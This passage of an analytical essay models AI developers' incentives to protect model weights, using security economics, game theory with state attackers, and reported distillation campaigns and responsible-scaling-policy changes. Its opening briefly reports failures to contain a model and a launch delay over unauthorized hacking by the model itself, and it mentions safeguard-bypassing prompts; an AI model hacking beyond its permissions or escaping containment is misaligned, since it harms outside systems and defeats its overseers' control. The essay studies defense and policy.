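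These were failures to contain a model, which is a different problem from protecting it against theft. The same caution applies to the most expensive step so far, Anthropic's decision on 30 November 2026 to delay its newest model by six weeks to work on protections, mainly against unauthorized hacking by the model itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that he could extend the delay if progress by January wasn't good enough (Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Giving up six weeks of sales shows that the company gives safety real weight. But the delay came after public embarrassment, which meant that some of the harm to outsiders now hurt Anthropic too, so it is hard to tell how much the company would have done for outsiders' sake alone.

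Security has improved over the longer run. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team grew from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people in early 2024. But the gap between what developers spend and what society would want can still widen as security teams grow, because more capable models increase the potential losses to both developers and outsiders. Suppose that in the invented example a better model doubles the developer's loss to $10 billion and quadruples the loss to outsiders to $80 billion. The developer would then raise its spending from $287 million to $448 million, but the social optimum would rise to more than $1.5 billion. The shortfall would more than double, from $479 million to about $1.1 billion.

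Developers probably spend too little on defending their models against states. Both their incentives and the level of protection they have reached suggest this. The evidence of underspending is much thinner for criminals and commercial pirates, where the developer's own losses are large.

### When a theft costs the developer more than it costs society

The external loss, assumed positive so far, may be negative for some models. Developers of those models would then spend more on security than society would want.

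When a developer decides how much to spend on security, it counts all the revenue it would lose to pirates, although society doesn't lose that money. If a customer switches to a pirate who charges half as much, the developer loses the whole payment, but the customer keeps half of it and the pirate gets the rest. Someone has to pay to run the model in either case. The lower price may also attract people who could never afford the original, and they benefit without anyone else losing.

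Suppose a stolen model is harmless, its theft costs the developer the usual $5 billion, and users and rivals gain $4 billion. Then E is minus $4 billion, and society loses only $1 billion overall. The social optimum on the first curve is $73 million. The developer still spends $287 million, which is $214 million too much, and this leaves society about $118 million worse off. If users and rivals gained more than about $4.7 billion, society would want no extra security at all.

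This sum omits the effect of theft on future models. A company that expects thieves to copy each new model has less reason to pay for training the next one, and the people who would have used that next model lose as well. Their loss belongs in E, and it could be small after a single theft but large if theft became routine. Societies accept patents and copyright for a similar reason, even though free copying of an existing invention or book would benefit more people today. The objection is therefore strongest for an occasional theft of a harmless model, especially one that resembles models anyone can already download.

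Washington's debate about distillation shows how easily people confuse the two kinds of loss. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, senior American officials accused Chinese companies of stealing from American ones, and seemed to care mainly about unfair competition. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* argued that the real reason to act was national security, because advanced models increasingly resemble weapons and Chinese developers tend to publish their weights, which gives non-state groups access to dangerous capabilities. The same distinction applies to theft. Lost sales are partly a transfer, but no one's savings offset the harm from putting a weapon in more hands. An American government that ignores foreign profits might still count sales lost to a Chinese company as a loss, minus what American customers save.

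A developer spends too little on security if a theft would harm outsiders more than it benefits them, and too much if the benefit would be larger. The benefit may well be larger for a model that drafts emails, but hardly for Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, according to *The Zero-Day Monster*. Anthropic gave only a limited set of organizations access to the model because of its capabilities, although the company could have sold access more widely. A developer that won't sell a model to the public even with safeguards presumably thinks that a thief's use of it without safeguards would do more harm than good. For such models, the original argument holds, and the developer's private optimum is too low.

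### Does better security make the race worse?

Another objection is that although theft is harmful, preventing it also does harm. *Hot Take*, a forum post, compares two extreme worlds. In one, anybody can steal any model, so few people try to train one because they can't gain profit or a military advantage from it. In the other, theft is impossible, and everyone races to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) because the first company or country to do so could dominate everyone else. Each improvement in security moves the world a little closer to the second.

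In a race between states, strong security raises the stakes for both the leader and the follower. If the loser can steal the winner's model within weeks, winning is worth less and losing is less frightening.

The post raises a difficulty with this argument. If investors feared theft, they wouldn't put money into companies that states can almost certainly steal from, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. One likely reason is that a developer keeps its customers when a state steals a model for its own intelligence service. Investors then lose little from weak defenses against spies and would gain little from strong ones, so better security against states should do little to speed up commercial investment. It should do more to attract government funding, because governments would be paying for a lead that rivals can't steal.

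Weak security can also make a race worse. A leading developer that wants to pause for safety tests has to worry that a rival will steal its current model and use the pause to overtake it. If its weights are secure, waiting is less risky. The developer may not use the time for caution, and a government with a secure lead might use it to dominate others. But Ladish argued that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to handle it carefully and would be under pressure to rush.

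In the invented example, moving from the private to the social optimum makes everyone together about $590 million a year better off. If the extra security also intensified the race, and the added danger had an expected cost of more than that, the developer should stop before reaching the social optimum. Nobody knows the real expected cost, and people who think a race could end in catastrophe will put it far higher than people who don't.

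The objection is strongest for a future model that would give its owner a decisive lead, where the main danger is that one company or government ends up with too much power. Even then, it supports slower development or shared control more directly than it supports weak security, which would let a thief decide who else gets the model. The objection is much weaker for a model whose main danger is misuse by criminals or terrorists. The forum post sets misuse aside and concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone who worries mainly about misuse.

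## How does one developer's security change what its rivals should spend?

A developer's expected loss depends partly on what its rivals spend on security, because several companies train models of about the same quality, and a thief who takes a model from one of them can undercut all the others. Economists call this situation interdependent security. The calculations so far cover each developer in isolation, so they leave out this effect.

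### Whose security counts?

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways that separate efforts can combine into a shared benefit. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the idea to computer systems and illustrated it with a city wall. In the total-effort case, the city's safety depends on the sum of the builders' efforts. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the lowest point of the wall. In the best-shot case, it depends on the highest of several walls.

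AI developers' security has elements of all three. Sharing intelligence about attackers is total effort, since each developer's contribution adds a little. Designing a secure data center is closer to best shot, because one good design can serve everybody. But against a thief who needs only one near-frontier model, security is weakest link, because the thief can go to whichever developer is easiest to rob.

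Suppose the invented example has two such developers, a theft from either costs each of them $5 billion, and the thief always tries the one that spends less on security. Only the smaller budget then matters. If one developer spends $100 million, the other gains nothing by spending more than that. If one spends $287 million or more, the other should stop at $287 million, the private optimum from before. Any equal pair of budgets between zero and $287 million is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing its own budget alone.

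Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a shared good less severely when it depends on the weakest link than when it depends on total effort. Varian's analysis helps explain why. When total effort matters, the party that gains most relative to its costs does all the work and the rest free-ride. A developer that cuts its budget in the weakest-link case lowers its own security too. If the two developers are alike, the best stable outcome is for each to spend $287 million, which is also what they would choose together if they ignored outsiders' losses.

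The outcome is worse when one developer has less to lose. If a theft would cost the rival only $1.25 billion, the rival will spend no more than $94 million on security, and the developer with $5 billion at stake should spend no more than that either. Together they would do best if each spent $206 million. This would cost the rival a net $41 million a year and save the other developer $172 million, so the other developer could profitably pay for some of the rival's security. Varian also found that when participants' costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as the number of participants grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom protection is very expensive.

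### Two developers and one expensive facility

If an isolated facility is the only effective protection, developers face an all-or-nothing choice about whether to build one. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies choices of this kind, starting with airlines that decide whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags still takes on bags from other airlines. The bag containing the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 started in Malta and was transferred at Frankfurt and then London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

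In their model, each of two firms loses L if disaster strikes, and can lose it only once. An unprotected firm causes its own disaster with probability p and passes one on to the other firm with probability q. Protection costs c and removes the firm's own risk, but not the risk from the other firm.

In this two-developer example, p = q = 0.3, L = $5 billion, and a facility costs c = $1.2 billion a year. A theft from either developer destroys the lead of both. The table shows one developer's expected annual cost, including losses.

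| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Developer builds | $1.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Developer doesn't build | $1.5 billion | $2.55 billion |

The $2.7 billion is the cost of the facility plus the expected loss from a 30 percent chance of theft from the rival. If neither developer builds a facility, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 percent, and the expected loss is $2.55 billion.

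If the rival builds, the developer should build too, because building lowers its annual cost from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion. If the rival doesn't, the developer shouldn't either, because building would raise its annual cost from $2.55 billion to $2.7 billion. The outcomes where both build and where neither builds are therefore both stable, but each developer is $1.35 billion a year better off when both build.

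The facility is worth less next to an unprotected rival because of the cases in which thieves would have robbed both companies. The probability of that is 9 percent, and in those cases the developer loses its lead whether or not it has protected itself. Nine percent of $5 billion is $450 million, so the facility's value falls from $1.5 billion to $1.05 billion. In symbols, a developer with an unprotected rival builds if

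c + qL < pL + (1 − p)qL,

which simplifies to c < pL(1 − q). With a protected rival, it builds if c < pL. Both outcomes are stable when the cost lies between these two values:

pL(1 − q) < c < pL.

| Yearly cost of the facility | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Below $1.05 billion | Both build, whatever they expect of each other |
| $1.05 billion to $1.5 billion | Either both build or neither does |
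| $1.5 billion to $2.55 billion | Neither builds, although both would be better off if both did |
| Above $2.55 billion | Neither builds, and neither would gain if both did |

If building costs between $1.5 billion and $2.55 billion, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best by not building, whatever the other does. Below $1.5 billion, each should build if it is confident enough that the other will. At $1.2 billion, for example, a developer should build if it thinks the chance that its rival will build is more than one third.

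At $1.2 billion, the trap disappears if a theft from the rival costs a developer less than two thirds as much as a theft of its own model. That is quite possible, since the developer would keep its reputation, have no break-in to clean up and perhaps win some of the rival's customers. The trap also disappears if a second theft does as much damage as the first, because the facility is then worth $1.5 billion whatever the rival does. The trap is most plausible when the main loss is a lead over the thief that all the top developers share.

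### How one developer can tip the others

The two developers can escape the trap if one builds first and the other can see that it has. The first knows that its rival will then prefer to follow, so it expects to pay $1.2 billion instead of $2.55 billion. Varian likewise found that, in the weakest-link case, the parties reach the best of the stable outcomes when one moves first and the other observes it. But security is hard to observe from outside, and publishing the details may help attackers.

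Each additional unprotected rival cuts the value of the facility by another 30 percent. The facility is worth $735 million with two such rivals and $360 million with four. Kunreuther and Heal found that in a computer network, the incentive to protect one machine approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines grows. The incentive falls less for airlines, because a bomb can destroy only one plane, while a virus can damage every machine on the network. A stolen model is like the virus, because it can compete with every developer at once.

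*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) examines tipping, in which a change by one firm leads all the others to follow. In one example with three airlines, a bomb would cost an airline 1,000, and screening costs two of the airlines 85 each. The third airline is by far the most likely to pass a bomb on to another airline. As long as it doesn't screen, screening is worth only about 71 to each of the other two. Once it does, screening is worth at least 90 to each of them, so both start screening.

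Sometimes when one developer builds a secure facility, its rivals follow one at a time. Suppose three developers have no facilities, and that a facility would cost $1 billion for one of them and $1.4 billion for each of the other two. A facility is worth only $735 million to a developer with two unprotected rivals, so nobody builds. If a government pays one of the $1.4 billion developers to build, a facility becomes worth $1.05 billion to the $1 billion developer, and it builds too. The last developer then has no unprotected rivals, which makes a facility worth $1.5 billion to it, so it also builds. The subsidized developer will want to keep its facility when the payments stop, because its rivals are now protected too.

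Tipping is much harder if every facility costs $1.2 billion, because a single unprotected rival is enough to deter a developer from building one. In a group of five, four would have to build before the last followed of its own accord. In *Modeling interdependent risks* (2007), Heal and Kunreuther showed that the smallest group able to tip the rest is also the cheapest to win over. In a computer network, that group consists of the members that endanger the others most. Among AI developers, the equivalent would be companies with weak defenses and models close to the frontier. Persuading the most careful developer to become more careful would do little to protect the others.

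Airlines can also refuse bags from any airline that doesn't screen them. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that the airlines' trade association could make this a rule. Common standards might play a similar role for AI developers, but a developer can't avoid the effects of a theft from its rival by refusing to deal with that rival.

### When protection sends the thief next door

Protecting one target can harm others. Kunreuther and Heal give the example of a burglar alarm with a sign outside, which protects one house but makes the neighbors' houses more attractive to burglars. If the loss falls only on the victim, as the cost of a leak of customers' data mostly does, developers may spend more on security than is good for them as a group.

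Suppose one thief has a 60 percent chance of robbing one of two developers, and is equally likely to choose either. A theft would cost the victim $5 billion, so each developer faces an expected loss of $1.5 billion. If one visibly protects itself by building a $2 billion facility, the thief turns to the other, whose expected loss doubles to $3 billion. Neither developer wants to build first, but if one does so for any reason, the other saves $1 billion by following. Afterwards neither wants to give up its facility, because it would then be the only easy target. Each has spent $2 billion to avoid an expected loss that was originally $1.5 billion.

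This is too much spending from the developers' point of view, but not necessarily from society's. If a theft would also cost outsiders $20 billion, it is well worth spending $4 billion on two facilities that end the threat. But if the thief can always find a third developer with an equally good model and no protection, the spending is wasted for society, because the facilities only change whose model the thief takes.

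A state that wants any near-frontier model may also move on to an easier target, but a theft from any developer destroys the lead they all share. Suppose the state has a 51 percent chance of success against whichever developer is unprotected. A developer that builds a secure facility alone then pays $1.2 billion and still expects to lose $2.55 billion, because the state can steal from its rival instead. If the rival has already built one, the developer can avoid the whole $2.55 billion expected loss by building too. The state's ability to switch targets therefore reduces the incentive to build first and increases the incentive to build once a rival has.

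Hidden protection has the opposite effect on neighbors. Kunreuther and Heal cite research on LoJack, a concealed device that helps recover stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so it makes stealing any car riskier, and its buyers receive less than 10 percent of the total benefit. A developer that secretly plants traps for intruders might similarly deter attacks on its rivals. It would have little reason to plant enough of them, and because the traps are secret, they wouldn't encourage rivals to do the same.

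### Competition further down the supply chain

Competition for customers can also lead to more spending than an industry would choose as a group. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider and the firms can all pay for safety training, which reduces costly errors. The curve that links training to the cost of errors has the same form as Gordon and Loeb's first family.

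In this model, competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, which lets it take business from its rivals, but the industry as a whole gains nothing from that shift. For five firms with moderately similar products, Tsoy's formulas can give a safety level about 50 percent above the one that maximizes industry profit, but about 3 percent below the one that maximizes the combined gains of the industry and consumers. Firms exceed that higher level only when competition is more intense.

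The provider, by contrast, may invest too little. Its safety training benefits all the firms that use the model, but the provider negotiates a fee with each firm separately and captures only part of the gain. Jointly, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety than these separate negotiations produce.

A frontier developer is in the position of the provider in Tsoy's main model, but the comparison with theft is loose. The model has only one provider, so it can't show how rival developers affect each other. It also assumes that the downstream firms are alike and leaves out catastrophic risks. The spending it describes improves an AI model's behavior but doesn't protect the weights. It is still useful for distinguishing safety that wins customers from a competitor, on which firms may overspend, from safety that benefits many others who don't pay for it.

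### Suppliers that several developers share

If developers use the same contractor, a break-in there can expose all of them. Kunreuther and Heal's example of a computer network fits this case, since a hacker who gets into one weak machine can often reach the others from inside.

Suppose both developers have built their facilities but give the same contractor access to their models, and the contractor has a 20 percent chance of letting a thief in. Each developer then has an expected loss of $1 billion. If fixing the contractor's security costs $1.5 billion, neither will pay for it alone, although it would prevent $2 billion in expected losses across the two. Each would prefer the other to pay, because one payment protects both.

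The contractor's weakness also makes the facilities less valuable. At a 20 percent risk, a facility that was worth $1.5 billion is worth only the $1.2 billion it costs. At any higher risk, a developer should stop paying for it unless someone fixes the contractor's security first.

The unauthorized access to Mythos Preview came through a contractor. A developer can refuse to work with an insecure supplier, but this is harder when only a few suppliers can do the job, and rivals are most likely to share those suppliers.

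### The price of falling behind

When security slows a developer down, it may lose customers to its rivals unless they slow down too.

The example of the two developers and the $1.2 billion facility changes if building alone shifts $500 million a year in profit to the rival. Once one developer has built, the other would pay $1.2 billion to follow. If it doesn't follow, it faces the usual $1.5 billion expected loss but gains $500 million from its rival's delay, for a net cost of $1 billion, so it should leave its model unprotected. Building first no longer persuades the rival to follow, and the only stable outcome is that neither builds. Any shift of more than $300 million a year turns the problem of trust into a prisoner's dilemma.

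Anthropic made a similar argument when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for deciding which safeguards its models need. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, though it already made some allowance for less careful rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

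Anthropic's own plans include keeping at least its ASL-3 protections and funding ambitious security research. Anthropic thinks some more dangerous models would probably need security at roughly RAND's SL4, but it includes that level only in its recommendations for the industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments.

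Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem". It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a post, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to introduce ASL-3 safeguards on its own at a reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and tests that couldn't show clearly whether a model had become dangerous.

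This matches the two-developer example fairly well, in which cheap protection is worth buying whatever rivals do, but expensive protection may be worth it only if they buy it too. But Anthropic's argument is about safety in general, including pauses in development, and not just theft. A company that simply wanted to spend less could give the same explanation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic is no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

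The new policy also contains commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still has an appendix on them. Such commitments remove the fear of being the only one to pay, but if every developer waits for the others, nobody has to start. An agreement could also make protection cheaper because, under the February policy, developers bound by a credible industry-wide regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their model weights.

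Some evidence suggests that developers follow each other's example. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy in 2023. But publishing a framework costs very little compared with building an isolated facility, so this is weak evidence of whether rivals would follow a developer that built one.

Anthropic's later six-week delay shows that a company may slow down at its own expense without having promised to, but a rival can't safely base its plans on such a decision.

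## What changes when the attacker is a state that adapts?

The Gordon–Loeb formulas treat the thief's behavior as fixed, but an intelligence agency can study a developer's defenses before it commits people and money, and can change its plans when the defenses change. The formulas understate what security spending achieves if the agency gives up in response, and overstate it if the agency tries harder. How a state reacts depends mostly on what the stolen model would be worth to it.

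### What a state would pay

A state may want a model for intelligence work or cyber operations, or because it fears falling behind a rival. The model's strategic value is what it is worth to the state for such military or political reasons, apart from its market value. No state publishes an estimate of this value, which could be far more than the developer stands to lose.

Even so, a state shouldn't pay the full strategic value to steal a model if it can get the same capability in another way. It could train its own model or distill the developer's. What the stolen weights are worth to the state, V, is therefore

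V = strategic value − (value of the best alternative − cost of that alternative).

As an invented example, suppose a model has a strategic value of $50 billion to a state. If the state could train an equally good model just as quickly for $5 billion, stealing would save it only that $5 billion, so V = $5 billion. If its own model would arrive late and so be worth only $40 billion, V rises to $15 billion. If the state has no other way to get the capability, V is the full $50 billion. Export controls on chips can put a state in that last position, though a state short of chips would also struggle to run a stolen model widely, which lowers the strategic value.

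### A contest for the weights

Economists often describe this kind of rivalry as a contest, in which each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If the state spends a on the attack and the developer spends d on defense, the probability of theft is

a / (a + d).

Here, each dollar of defense offsets a dollar of attack. The 30 percent baseline from the earlier example no longer applies, because any attack on an undefended model now succeeds. The variable d is everything the developer spends on defense against this state.

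The state chooses a to maximize V · a/(a + d) − a. The developer chooses d to minimize L · a/(a + d) + d. If they choose at the same time, each spends until its last dollar brings exactly one dollar of benefit:

V · d/(a + d)² = 1 and L · a/(a + d)² = 1.

Dividing one condition by the other gives a/d = V/L, so each side spends in proportion to what it has at stake. The solution is

d = VL²/(V + L)², with a probability of theft of V/(V + L).

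The developer's own loss is still $5 billion. If the state also values the model at $5 billion, each side spends $1.25 billion and the theft succeeds half the time. If the state values it at $50 billion, the developer spends only $0.41 billion, the state spends $4.1 billion, and the theft succeeds 91 percent of the time.

The developer spends most when the state values the model as much as the developer does. Against a state that valued it at only $500 million, the developer would again spend $0.41 billion, and the theft would succeed 9 percent of the time. The budget would be that low because the threat is weak, whereas against the state that values the model more than the developer does, it is low because spending does so little to prevent the theft.

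The contest also shows how far assuming a fixed probability of theft can mislead. If the developer facing the $50 billion state doubles its defense from $0.41 billion to $0.83 billion and the state's effort stays the same, the probability falls from 91 to 83 percent. But a state that sees the change and responds in its own interest raises its effort to $5.6 billion, and the probability falls only to 87 percent. The $5 billion state instead cuts its effort slightly when the developer doubles its defense from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, so the probability falls to 29 percent rather than the 33 percent that a fixed effort would give.

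### Why a private developer gives up

Against the $50 billion state, the developer spends $413 million to prevent about $455 million of expected loss, which leaves it only $41 million better off than with no defense. If it also had to pay a start-up cost of more than $41 million, for example to design a secure building, it would do best to spend nothing against this state.

A planner who counts all $25 billion of losses would spend $5.6 billion, more than 13 times the developer's budget, and the probability of theft would be 67 percent. In the earlier example, where the thief didn't react, the social optimum was only 2.7 times the private one. The planner's larger budget achieves surprisingly little because the state responds by raising its effort from $4.1 billion to $11.1 billion. Society ends up about $0.9 billion better off than under the developer's choice.

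These efforts may be unrealistically large. RAND's top class of attacker has a budget of up to $1 billion for one operation, although that figure understates what such a state can do. If the state couldn't usefully spend more than that, the developer would spend $1.24 billion and the probability of theft would be 45 percent. The planner would spend $4 billion and cut the probability to 20 percent. A developer therefore has much more reason to resist if something other than the model's value limits the attack, such as a shortage of skilled hackers.

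Outsiders also tend to lose more when the state gains more. A model worth $50 billion to one government as a military tool probably causes that government's rivals more than the $20 billion in losses that the example assigns to outsiders. Larger losses to outsiders raise the planner's best budget but not the developer's.

### Deterrence by cost

A developer that builds its defenses first, and lets the state see them, may end the attempts altogether. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. That description fits buildings and hardware, which take years to put in place, better than it fits daily monitoring.

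If a model is worth V to the state, and the state knows the defender has spent d, the state does best to spend √(Vd) − d, which makes the probability of theft 1 − √(d/V). Once d reaches V, the state does best to spend nothing, so deterrence costs the defender as much as the model is worth to the state. The last dollar needed to reach that point lowers the probability of theft by about 1/(2V), so it pays for itself only if the defender's loss from theft is at least 2V.

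| Value to the state | Losses counted | Both choose at once | Defender commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Developer's $5 billion | $1.25 billion, 50% theft | $1.25 billion, 50% theft |
| $5 billion | All $25 billion | $3.47 billion, 17% theft | $5 billion, no attempt |
| $50 billion | Developer's $5 billion | $0.41 billion, 91% theft | $0.13 billion, 95% theft |
| $50 billion | All $25 billion | $5.56 billion, 67% theft | $3.13 billion, 75% theft |

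In the second row, the planner pays $5 billion and the state doesn't attack. The developer alone would pay to deter a state only if the state valued the model at $2.5 billion or less. At exactly $2.5 billion, the developer would spend half of what it could lose, well above the 37 percent limit.

Against the $50 billion state, the developer spends even less when it moves first, because it expects the state to respond by spending more. When the developer spends $0.41 billion on defense, one more dollar leads the state to spend another $4.50. Even the planner should accept a high risk of theft in that case. Deterring this state would cost $50 billion, which is worth paying only if the total loss is at least $100 billion. A military advantage doesn't meet that threshold if one country gains as much as others lose.

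Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, split the defense into two parts. They study flaws in AI systems that are already in use, such as a prompt that gets past the safeguards. The defender chooses how fast it finds and fixes flaws before anyone exploits them (the discovery rate, m) and how fast it ends a break-in (the repair rate, μ). The attacker sees both rates and chooses how hard to search. Its chance of finding a flaw first is its own search rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates, which is the same contest as before. If it wins, it gains g per unit of time until the repair. It stays away when

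m × μ ≥ g · r/c,

where r is how productive each unit of its effort is and c is what that unit costs. Halving the attacker's costs doubles the protection needed. The defender can meet the condition through better discovery, faster repair or both, since the two rates multiply.

Whether deterrence is worth buying is a separate question. Suppose θ is the right side of the condition and ℓ is the defender's loss per unit of time. If the defender's existing rates of discovery and repair don't already deter the attacker, deterrence is the best choice when an extra unit of discovery costs no more than ℓ/(2θ), or when an extra unit of repair costs no more than ℓm₀²/(2θ²), where m₀ is the existing discovery rate. In Majumdar and Chavan's illustration, θ is 4, ℓ is 8 and both existing rates are 1, so the limits are 1 for discovery and 0.25 for repair. If discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the defender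 does best to buy a little of each, and the attacker still gets in one time in three, down from one in two. These figures are invented to show how the formulas work, and nobody has calibrated them to real attacks.

Stolen weights fit this model badly in one respect, because a developer can throw an intruder out but can't undo a theft, so deterrence depends almost entirely on discovery. If a flaw in a running system would stay useful for two weeks and a stolen model for two years, deterring the theft requires a discovery rate 52 times as high, other things equal. Limiting how fast data can leave a building restores some of the value of a quick response, because if copying the weights takes weeks, the developer may catch the intruder before the copy is complete.

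Deterrence also requires the state to believe the defenses exist. A developer that keeps its best protections secret may catch more spies, but it deters fewer.

### Wearing the defenses down

An attacker can also spend money on making existing defenses less effective. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, separates this from effort that simply makes attacks stronger. In his model, the probability of a breach through one route is

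q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)].

Here q₀ is the baseline probability, h is how much the attacker's AI strengthens the attack, d is the intensity of the defender's AI effort, and s is the quality of the defender's warning signals. The defense's effectiveness, δ, falls as the attacker learns to evade it.

With a baseline of 30 percent, no strengthening of the attack (h = 1) and a defense strong enough that δds = 9, the chance of a breach is 4.1 percent. If the attacker learns enough to halve δ, the chance rises to 7.2 percent. Learning to evade defenses would gain the attacker nothing against an undefended target, but an attacker can gain more by studying a target as its defenses grow. Extra defense can therefore increase the attacker's effort at first, then reduce it. In the contest for the weights, the state's effort likewise rises with d until d reaches a quarter of V, then falls.

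Bono's main result concerns defenders with many routes to guard. Suppose a fixed capacity for handling warnings has to cover ten routes. If a warning on one route gives no information about the other nine, the effectiveness of an extra unit of attack relative to an extra unit of defense is initially ten times what it would be with a single route. If warnings carry over halfway between routes, the factor drops to 1.8, and if they carry over completely, it is 1. A developer with several data centers and contractors may therefore get more from connecting its logs than from buying another tool for each site. But Bono notes that if the attacker comes in through a compromised supplier, connected warnings can't stop the entry and can only help detect what the attacker does next.

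This kind of detection can make complicated attacks unprofitable, but Bono doesn't expect it to keep a state away from a sufficiently valuable target. The state would switch to simpler methods that set off fewer alarms. To steal model weights, for example, it might recruit an employee.

He also argues that companies will spend too much on private defenses that push attackers toward someone else, and too little on sharing warnings, because each company gets only part of the benefit. He doesn't derive this from a model with several defenders. His point about warnings agrees with recent official advice on distillation, which is already a cheaper way for foreign developers to copy frontier capabilities.

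### The route that needs no break-in

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies: more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a later, larger campaign of 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven labs based in China, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

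The copiers adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic closed. Companies can also buy logs of legitimate users' conversations with American models, a method that is much harder to block, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

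Anthropic competes with these companies and uses its findings to argue for export controls, so it isn't a neutral source. But NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made much the same accusation in September. It accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, which shortens their timelines and lowers their training costs. China has publicly rejected such claims. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns, which is a weaker charge than directing them. The number of exchanges shows how much the companies took but doesn't measure how much their models improved.

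Distillation makes stealing the weights less valuable to a state. If, in the invented example, a distilled copy costs $1 billion and delivers $45 billion of the $50 billion strategic value, the state can net $44 billion without stealing the weights, so the theft is worth only $6 billion to it. If a theft would still cost the developer $5 billion, the developer would spend $1.24 billion on defense instead of $0.41 billion, and the probability of theft would fall from 91 to 55 percent.

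But distillation also reduces what the developer has left to protect. If rivals who distill the model have already taken $3 billion of the developer's $5 billion, a theft of the weights would cost it only another $2 billion. Its best budget against the same state is then $375 million, at which the theft succeeds 75 percent of the time. So widespread distillation strengthens the case for protecting weights if it reduces the thief's gain by a larger proportion than the developer's remaining loss, and weakens it if the reverse is true.

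Countermeasures against distillation also give the state more reason to steal the weights. If they cut the value of a distilled copy from $45 billion to $20 billion, the value of the weights to the state rises from $6 billion to $31 billion. A developer that makes distillation harder should therefore strengthen the protection of its weights at the same time.

The agencies advise developers to share information about campaigns and to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, which makes copying less useful. Developers can also shorten the reasoning a model shows or quietly send suspects to a weaker model, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). An article in Just Security favors legal penalties that escalate in phases, which would instead give copiers more to lose. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*,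 Uren (2026) doubted that the American government's plans would frighten Chinese labs.

None of this helps a state copy a model it can't query, so weights are most worth stealing and guarding when a developer keeps a model for itself or a few chosen customers.

### Can anyone stop a determined state?

Some people think that no company can keep out the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worthwhile. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, calls them "security doomers" and sets out their case before answering it in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay from soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. They argue that an attacker has many possible ways in and needs only one to work. Chinese hackers stole millions of security clearance applications from the American government. Iran took the protection of its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz very seriously, but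 Israel and the United States still sabotaged it with Stuxnet, an operation that reportedly cost around a billion dollars. They also argue that a company that accepted a 50 percent slowdown for security would lose to its rivals.

Brundage accepts most of this. He thinks it would be too expensive to protect a large share of the ideas behind AI models, because a person can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. He considers weights easier to protect because they take up terabytes, almost nobody needs direct access to them, and a developer can limit what passes through a data center's cables. He would accept imperfect protection if it made stealing the weights cost much more than building an equivalent model, so that a state would prefer to build.

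Brundage points to two successes. Nobody has stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and companies routinely protect cryptographic keys that the whole internet relies on and that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. The keys are the better comparison because, like model weights, they can be copied without removing the original. But a key is far smaller and easier to keep inside one specialized device, while a popular model has to run on thousands of chips. Brundage himself wrote that the hardware features meant to shield weights in use couldn't yet handle models of that size.

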